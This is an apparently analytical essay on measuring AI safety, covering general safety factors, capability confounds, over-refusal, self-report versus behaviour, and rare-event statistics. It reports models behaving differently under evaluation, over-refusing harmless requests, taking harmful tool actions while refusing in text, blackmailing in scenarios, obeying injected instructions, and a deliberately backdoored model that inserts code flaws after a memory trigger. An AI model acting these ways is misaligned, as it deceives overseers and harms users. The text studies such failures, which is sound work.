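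The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. This third factor is based on just two benchmarks, which are the only ones of the eight that score answers by matching set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method.

Averaging scores for refusing harmful requests with scores for avoiding over-refusal can hide opposite behaviour. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on HarmBench and none on OR-Bench-Hard, and a model that refuses nothing gets the reverse, so both average 50%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the mean correlation between the parts of the combined three-benchmark score from −0.18 to 0.78. But the resulting score measures strictness, and the strictest model is not necessarily the best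 behaved.

### What an average discards

An average hides which items a model failed, and item response theory can also recover some of that information. Suppose two models each take two items, one of difficulty −1 and one of difficulty 3, both with a discrimination of 1.5. One model passes only the easy item, and the other passes only the hard one. Both score 50% and get the same ability estimate, θ = 1. But at that ability, the first pattern has a probability of about 0.91 and the second about 0.002. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a model's whole set of answers is, given its estimated ability. In human testing, a very improbable set can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

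Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models after telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, only to the kind of harm the model handled worst in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in the rest. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the person-fit statistic flagged 90% of the runs in which extra caution was limited to one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs with extra caution throughout, since a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs.

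The method can therefore show that an average is a poor summary of a particular model. But it needs answers to the relevant items, so it cannot reveal a fault in a situation the test leaves out. The researchers also warn that a model that varies its answers strategically might be harder to catch than one following a simple instruction.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found one dominant factor in MultiJail, a set of 3,150 prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the minimum ratio of 3 they had set. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

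MultiJail tests only whether a model refuses. The result fits well with the refusal-strictness factor, because models that refuse one sort of harmful request tend to refuse others, but it is not evidence that refusal correlates with honesty or with accepting shutdown. The sample was also effectively smaller than 61, because the 61 "model configurations" were 16 models, most of them run at several output-randomness settings, and each model's abilities were almost identical across settings.

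Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours cover far more than refusal, but none of them tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Their scoring guide asks for helpful responses, but no separate score measures overcaution. Adding several that do would probably have produced some of the negative correlations that appeared in the eight benchmarks.

Tests of agents have even less in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe conduct in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. The models ranked quite differently on the three benchmarks, and parallel analysis retained no factors. Wang and colleagues point out that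 18 models are too few to establish a factor structure, so the result does not rule out a common factor.

| Study | What the tests cover | Models in the factor analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 37 behaviours, many of them under pressure | 24 | One factor, 60% of variance |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness | 134 | At least two factors |
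| Zhang and colleagues | Refusal in ten languages | 61 configurations of 16 models | One factor, borderline on a second dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents judging, resisting and doing harm | 18 | No factor retained |

Small samples can also produce patterns by chance. When Wang and colleagues had only seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

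In Petrova and Burden's study, one judge scored every behaviour, so part of the factor could be a halo effect like the one suspected in personality ratings. They had two other models, from OpenAI and Google, re-score about 450 transcripts. The main judge, Claude, agreed fairly well with the other two (correlations of 0.72 and 0.77) and showed almost no bias towards Claude models. This check does not rule out a halo effect, because the same polished style might influence all three judges' scores. A better test would have a different judge score each behaviour and measure how far the correlations between behaviours fell, as psychologists did with ratings by different people.

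Developers' training could also produce a general factor. A company that invests heavily in safety probably trains its models against many faults at once, so its models would do well on many behaviours even if each depended on separate training. Petrova and Burden accept that they cannot use their data to distinguish this effect from a real unified construct.

### Capability as a common cause

Greater capability alone might also raise models' scores on many safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and used the first component, which explained 70.8% of the variance across chat models, as each model's capability score. They then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

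Ren and colleagues found that two tests used to measure alignment correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two replies. The capability tests correlated with one another about as closely, at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety. The models they tested are now old, and both tests measure what people like in an assistant more than whether it avoids harm. But later studies have followed them in checking whether safety scores correlate with capability.

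In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a capabilities index across the 19 models that had both figures. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance, the square of 0.72. With only 19 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could explain anywhere from about 15% to 77% of the variance.

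This overlap matters because more capable models do not always behave better. Wang and colleagues combined two tests of knowledge into one score, which correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The more knowledgeable models therefore tended to behave worse in those scenarios. If a general safety factor largely measures capability, it could rank worse-behaved models as safer in situations like these.

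An agent can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit, as does one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm result of the 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, which suggests that it was not especially good at telling safe conduct from unsafe.

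### Traits that can be too strong or too weak

The two-parameter formula assumes that more is always better, which is wrong for a propensity such as caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express their "ideal band" by multiplying two curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first curve lowers the result for a model with too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it for a model with too much. The factor A scales the result so that a model in the middle of the band always succeeds, and the slope a is steeper for narrow bands.

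In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10 and two gambles, and the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, and a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time. A very cautious model at 3 and a reckless one at −5 each choose correctly only about 4% of the time. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter one.

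This could explain why HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard conflict. A model should be strict enough to refuse harmful requests but lenient enough to answer harmless ones that look suspicious. If a single propensity to refuse determined both scores, they would move in opposite directions. The correlation between them is strong but not perfect, so models may also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. A model that does this well can pass both tests, which it could not do through strictness or leniency alone.

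So far, measuring propensities in this way has improved predictions only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took six existing tests, such as law-school admission questions, and trained classifiers to predict which items each of 12 models would get right. The classifiers first used only the abilities each item requires. Adding the propensities each item calls for raised the AUC by 0.019 on tests the classifier had not seen and by a negligible 0.0015 on familiar ones. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, which they have not yet tested.

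Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the approach from four propensities to 28, including altruism, conformity and need for power. GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 items to suit particular bands, and GPT-5.1 estimated each item's band without seeing the intended one. Both limits of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level, on a scale from −3 to 3, for 83.2%. The two models therefore agreed fairly well about what the items mean. The researchers stress that they have no ground truth for the bands, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities.

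### What a general factor would imply for untested behaviour

Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict its performance on untested behaviours, which would help developers anticipate failures before release. How well this works depends on the behaviour's loading. The general factor would account for about 60% of the differences between models on a behaviour like most of the 37, with a loading near 0.78, but almost none on one like self-preservation. Nobody can know a behaviour's loading without measuring the behaviour in a range of models. Behaviours also often remain untested because they are rare or hard to stage, which is a reason to doubt that they resemble the tested ones.

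Some evidence suggests that a common factor helps predict cases close to the tested ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted their model of refusals to data from nine languages and predicted which responses would be safe in a tenth, with an AUC of 0.875. Predictions based on past safety rates in each language were no better than chance, because the new language had no past rates. But the prompts were translations of ones the language models had already faced. Using how a model handles flattery to predict whether it will misuse a password would require generalising much further.

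The cause of the factor also matters, as it does for g. If the factor reflects a general disposition, that disposition should carry over to new situations that call on it. If it instead comes from developers training for the same list of behaviours, it might not predict behaviours missing from that list. Training a model on one behaviour and measuring whether the others improve could help to separate these explanations.

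Even a very strong general factor would only help to rank models, because the analysis rescales every behaviour to the same mean, which removes the information about how often models fail. Protecting private data had a high loading, 0.809, yet the 24 models averaged 2.56 out of 5 on it. GPT-4o scored 3.69 overall but 1.67 on this behaviour. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 4.66, but scored 3.36 against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

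## Whether a model's answers about itself predict what it does

Some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage, so researchers may instead ask the model what it would do in them. Some give models personality questionnaires written for people, and others describe a dilemma and have the model choose an action. These answers are easy to turn into trait scores, but the scores can predict conduct only if the model acts the way its answers suggest.

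### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to 12 chat models, six small and six large. One questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits, and the other measured self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

The researchers then tested five behaviours. For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. For stereotyping, it paired words such as "good" and "bad" with, for example, typically Black and typically White names. For two measures of honesty, it answered factual questions, and the researchers checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its answer. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing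 opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

Psychologists know roughly which traits go with more or less of each behaviour in people. Self-regulation, for instance, goes with less risk-taking. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times per task, varying the standing instructions, the random seed and the randomness of the output. They then estimated how the model's trait scores related to its behaviour across the runs. They counted a match when the relationship had the same direction as in people, so guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

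The results were close to chance. Match rates ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and from 45% to 57% across the tasks. Only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans. Some larger models had higher match rates (64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B), but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

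Han and colleagues also instructed the models to take on an agreeable persona. Self-rated agreeableness rose so much that the researchers could easily tell from the questionnaire which runs had the instruction, but they mostly could not tell from how sycophantic the model was.

The scores for individual models compare each model with itself under slightly different settings. Training a model as an assistant had already cut the variability of its Big Five answers by 40%, which left little variation to predict behaviour from (range restriction). The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence about whether questionnaires can rank models against each other.

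### Questions about one behaviour

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, so the problem might be the questionnaire itself. Much the same team tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which measures a person's attitudes and intentions towards one specific act. A model rated whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than how cautious it was in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

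The team tested 11 models on four tasks, with about 54 runs for each model on each task. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one with no record of its answers.

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

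Specific questions predicted behaviour better than the Big Five, which had correlations of at most 0.07 with the first three behaviours even in a shared conversation. The negative figures for stereotyping mean that models showed more bias in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid it.

The sycophancy result shows that a questionnaire can change the behaviour it appears to predict. The models gave similar answers about sycophancy whether their behaviour was tested in the same conversation or a separate one, but their behaviour in one set-up had no relation to their behaviour in the other. When the questions were still in view, they acted in line with their answers. Separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use, where a model has not just filled in a questionnaire. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a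 clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour.

### Advice in realistic scenarios

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026), compares models' self-ratings with the advice the models give users. The researchers began with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could describe a way of advising people. For example, they turned a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you into a recommendation that people do so.

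Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Each scenario offers two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 remained after this check. For each of these, ten other people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the action they thought preferable.

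The researchers sampled 20 short replies per scenario from each of 25 models, and each reply had to recommend one action. Small models often did little better than chance at matching the majority of people. The best models recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of scenarios where between 80% and 90% of people agreed. When people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. The models therefore had steady tendencies that an accurate self-description could have captured.

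Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these tendencies with the models' self-ratings, using only scenarios on which people disagreed. If one answer were plainly right, a model might choose it against its usual tendency. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The share of impulsive choices depends on how tempting the scenario's writer made them, so this contrast is weaker evidence than how the models rank against each other. Even by ranking, the self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive, assertive or empathetic than others.

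### How well models know their own tendencies

Models might answer such questions from general knowledge about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. They checked whether the model could predict which conditions would produce more of the behaviour.

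| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

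Models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general, and other models' estimates were at least as accurate. The answers therefore contained some information, but little that was specific to the model giving them. They were also biased, as models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement, although the data are consistent with a small one.

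A model's promise of good conduct can also fail to predict what it does. In every run of an experiment reported in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent strongly committed to following the rules. Under pressure, the agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Their commitments were practically identical, so nobody could have used them to rank the models.

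### From answers to agents

A model that described its conduct in conversation accurately might still behave differently with tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire points out the moral issue, whereas an agent has to find the relevant facts among its messages and files.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its actions from many small commands, each of which may look harmless.
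- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually takes one reply. An agent acts, sees the result and adjusts, often over many steps.
- **Internal processing.** An agent's scaffold can add planning, memory and prompts to reason, so earlier events affect later decisions.

Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, so any single answer is an unreliable guide. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, escalate over many turns, and a test of one reply cannot reveal a model's weakness to them. A simple scaffold raised a model's success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This result concerns capability, and a model could become much better at puzzles without becoming more willing to do harm.

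Comparisons of chat and agent behaviour are more direct evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so its chat score would have been a misleading guide to its conduct as an agent.

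A model's words and actions can conflict even within one case. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a judge examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call during a safety test. In 8.6% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting to it in its text. A tester who read only the text could have marked these cases as safe. The share of such cases was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1.

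Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider both their theoretical reasons and their evidence preliminary, and say the usual size of the gap between chat and agent behaviour is unknown. They particularly doubt that a model's answers predict rare, severe outcomes. A short description fits many real situations, and perhaps only a few of them would lead to disaster. To forecast its own conduct, a model would have to identify those few and estimate how likely they are.

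### Evidence that answers can be informative

Choices in described dilemmas seem to reveal more than direct questions about values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas with two options each. In one, an AI system learns that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each option from a list of 16, including truthfulness and care. When a model chose an option, the values behind that option scored a win over those behind the other, and the researchers used these wins to rank the values the way chess ratings rank players.

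GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also asked directly which values mattered more. Their stated rankings had correlations of −0.12 and −0.32 with the rankings from their choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

Chiu and colleagues then examined whether values predict risky behaviour. Within the dilemmas, choices that expressed truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as other choices to involve power-seeking, while those that expressed creativity were 2.89 times as likely. These figures are weak evidence that values predict behaviour, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks of the same actions. An option it labelled truthful was unlikely to also get the label "deception".

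A separate test on HarmBench's harmful requests is more persuasive. Across 28 models, six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), and those that ranked care, learning or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55). Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation among the 16, so there is probably a real relationship. But even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the models' ranks, and several of the 28 were different sizes of the same model. Because HarmBench tests what a model writes, the study also does not show that value rankings predict what an agent does.

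Researchers still use the dilemmas to measure misalignment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a "misalignment score", the percentage of the time that the model chooses a risky option when a dilemma includes one.

The best evidence that models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour comes from models that researchers deliberately made harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across the 15 versions, including the originals, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of their replies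 to 320 provocative prompts.

These versions differed far more than the models a buyer or regulator would normally compare, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. If the self-ratings of a new group have a standard deviation u times the original one, a correlation of r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same. If 0.79 were an ordinary correlation and the new group varied only a quarter as much, it would fall to about 0.31. Self-ratings might therefore expose a badly damaged model but be of little help in choosing between two normal ones.

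Retraining also improved the self-ratings more than the behaviour, so the self-ratings overstated its success. For the versions trained on trivia, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

### Scores based on observed behaviour

The objections to self-report do not apply when a judge scores what the model did, as in an automated audit with simulated tools, because a flattering self-description does not affect the score. Many harmlessness scores, however, come from chat alone. A refusal in chat is real conduct for a chatbot, but it does not directly test what an agent does with its tools.

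Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young similarly accept that questionnaires could be valid for narrow risks in chat. They consider HarmBench more credible than a typical questionnaire because the text it elicits can itself be harmful, and AgentHarm more credible still because it tests agents. But they say neither benchmark's construct validity has been demonstrated.

Observing a model's behaviour in one situation also doesn't show whether it will behave the same way in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a few tests can show that a car is safe because it will perform similarly in many other conditions, but nobody can assume this of a language model.

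To test this, Blandfort and Pawar had a model generate new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, observed how the tested models behaved in them, and used the results to predict behaviour in the original conditions. The average correlation was 0.14, lower than the 0.24 from asking models that had seen the test questions. On agentic misalignment, which covers conduct such as blackmail, observation did much better, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.19 for self-report from a description. That advantage may be partly luck, since the correlation dropped to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real test items. All these figures measure how well a method predicts which conditions are riskiest for a given model, so they do not show how well observed behaviour would rank models.

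Records of real work are less artificial than staged scenarios. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from what agents did in actual use, keeping behaviours that are stable within a model and differ between models. Researchers still need to check such records against what models do in rare high-stakes cases.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking an assessment by training models to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether the assessment detects it across different scaffolds and situations. An assessment that misses the tendency is inadequate. Detecting it shows some validity, but the assessment might still miss a model that recognises the test and hides what it would otherwise do.

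## How much an average can say about a rare event

A model's average score can be a poor guide to a rare event, even if the test records its behaviour accurately and the model doesn't act differently because it is being tested. This is partly because rare failures barely change an average, and most tests are too small to contain any.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a tester scores each response by the money it costs the user. Model A always gives slightly poor advice, which costs the user one cent each time. Model B gives perfect advice except in one case in 100,000, when it costs the user $1,000. Both models cost the user an average of one cent per response. Over a million uses, A causes a million trivial losses, while B causes about ten serious ones.

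Models A and B both lose an average of one cent per response, but a test of ordinary size would not show that their averages are equal. Over 2,000 responses, A's measured average would be one cent. B has a 98% chance of making no mistakes, which would put its measured average at zero. If it made one mistake, its measured average would be 50 cents, which is 50 times the true figure.

Scoring responses from 0 to 1 makes the problem worse, because a catastrophic response can lose at most one point. If a judge gives each of A's responses 0.99, A's true average is 0.99 and B's is 0.99999. B now looks better, although the two do users the same amount of harm on average.

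Real models sometimes fail in this concentrated way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems, changing the names and numbers. In one problem, someone juggles 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when that fraction was 2/7. On another problem, two models, both more than 99.9% accurate, had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference. These are arithmetic errors rather than misconduct, but they show that nearly perfect scores can hide concentrated failures and large relative differences in failure rate.

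### What a clean record rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. Solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which doctors know as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the rule so that they don't assume a technique is safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

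| Clean independent trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.1497% | 0.15% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Benchmarks often sample each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that four models looked similar with up to three samples per prompt but differed substantially with 20 to 100.

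The last row shows how much testing, without a single failure, is needed to support a bound of one in 100,000. Testing self-driving cars poses the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate is harder than bounding it, and the same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.

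Language models can be tested in bulk, but Kim and colleagues estimate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million samples. Testers can use fewer samples by concentrating on inputs likely to cause failures or by extrapolating from the worst results.

The rule of three depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook:

- **The trials must be independent.** Four responses to each of 500 scenarios make 2,000 responses, but if a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, they are worth only 500 trials. The bound is then 0.6% instead of 0.15%. A clean record cannot reveal which figure is right. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had this problem with repeated treatments of the same children. With no adverse events to analyse, the researchers could not estimate how far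 a child's reactions would resemble each other, so they calculated bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.
- **The judge must notice failures.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judge catches only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles.
- **The trials must resemble the cases of interest.** If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of not including it. A model that fails every time the situation arises would then usually have a clean record.

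A study of rare events can accidentally include no such events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how a model responds when its tools fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, there were so few trials that the tools never failed. The resulting curve looked just like the predicted collapse in the model's response, and only the raw counts showed that the response to failure had not been tested at those rates.

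An upper bound is also a poor forecast. Multiplying 0.15% by a million uses gives 1,500 failures, but that is close to the highest number consistent with the data, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed appear more common than it is.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining the data with what people already know. In this Bayesian approach, an analyst starts with a range of plausible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. After 2,000 trials without a failure, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different expected failure rates, about one in 2,000 and one in 4,000. If the analyst instead treats experience with similar models as equivalent to one failure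 in 10,000 trials, the same 2,000 trials lower the estimate only to one in 12,000. That estimate comes mostly from the earlier models, so it is reliable only if the new model resembles them.

### Base rates and false alarms

Developers can also use scores to pick out individual cases, for example by sending every transcript with a low harmlessness score to a human reviewer. The share of flagged cases that are real failures depends heavily on the base rate of failures.

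Psychologists described the limits of predicting infrequent events in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide as an example. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone.

Suppose a judge model reads a million transcripts, flags 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts.

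| Base rate of failure | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged cases that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it classifies 99.0% of transcripts correctly. Flagging nothing would classify 99.99% correctly, so by Meehl and Rosen's standard the judge is worse than no judge at all.

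That standard treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong if a missed failure could do serious harm. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the judge catches 90 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms. It is worth using if missing a failure is more than about 111 times as bad as having to check a false alarm. A flagged transcript is about 89 times as likely as an average one to contain a failure, so the flags are a good way to decide what to read first, but a flag is not enough to conclude that a particular transcript shows misconduct.

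### When a modest correlation is useful

A weak correlation can also be useful for telling language models apart, even when it cannot predict individual failures. A threshold model shows how. It assumes that each case has a liability, an unobserved measure of how close the language model comes to failing. The liability depends partly on the language model's trait and partly on everything else about the case. The language model fails when the liability passes a threshold.

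Let the trait and the liability both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.3. The trait then explains only 9% of the variation in liability. For an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, the threshold must be 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. For a model whose trait is x standard deviations to the bad side of average, the failure rate is

P(failure) = Φ((0.3x − 3.72) / √(1 − 0.3²))

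where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Model's trait | Failures per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations to the good side | 0.3 |
| 1 standard deviation to the good side | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.8 |
| 1 standard deviation to the bad side | 17 |
| 2 standard deviations to the bad side | 54 |

A model one standard deviation worse than average on the trait fails about 13 times as often as a model one standard deviation better. That difference matters when choosing between them, although even the worse model avoids failure in 99.98% of cases. In the same example, the correlation between the trait and failure itself, recorded as yes or no, is only about 0.01. A researcher who looked only at that correlation might wrongly dismiss the trait as irrelevant.

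The gap is so large because the models are well apart and the threshold lies far out in the tail, where a small shift of the whole curve greatly changes the share beyond it. If the models differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation, as models with nearly equal scores might, their failure rates would differ by about 14%.

### When the failure depends on a trigger

The 13-fold gap depends on an assumption about the tail that ordinary test results cannot confirm. Suppose the trait and the liability still correlate at 0.3 in ordinary cases, but the liability never reaches the threshold by itself. Failures happen only when a trigger appears, which it does once in 10,000 cases regardless of the trait. The overall failure rate and the correlation in ordinary cases barely change, but models on the good and bad sides of the trait now fail equally often. If such a trigger caused half the failures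 and the ordinary process caused the rest, the gap would be about 2.4-fold.

Statisticians study this as tail dependence. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, describe it as the amount of dependence in a corner of a joint distribution, where both quantities are extreme. A tester needs observations from that corner to estimate it, and a test with few or no failures lacks them.

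If the tests never include the trigger for a failure, a model with the fault and a model without it would give the same responses, so neither the average nor any other calculation from those responses could tell them apart. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code only after someone had used it several times with the same memory file. A test that started each conversation afresh would never have triggered the behaviour.

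According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company relies less on audits to find such context-dependent faults and more on monitoring its own staff's use of the model. Monitoring may cover situations that test writers did not think of, but it can miss a trigger that staff never encounter.

### Failure rate and risk

A lower failure rate does not necessarily mean less harm. Expected harm is

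exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of times the model could fail, and severity is the average harm per failure. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many risky tasks and each failure does four times as much harm. The expected harm doubles, because 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 2. High exposure alone can make a low failure rate matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a "safe" model's rare harmful outputs would still occur at deployment scale.

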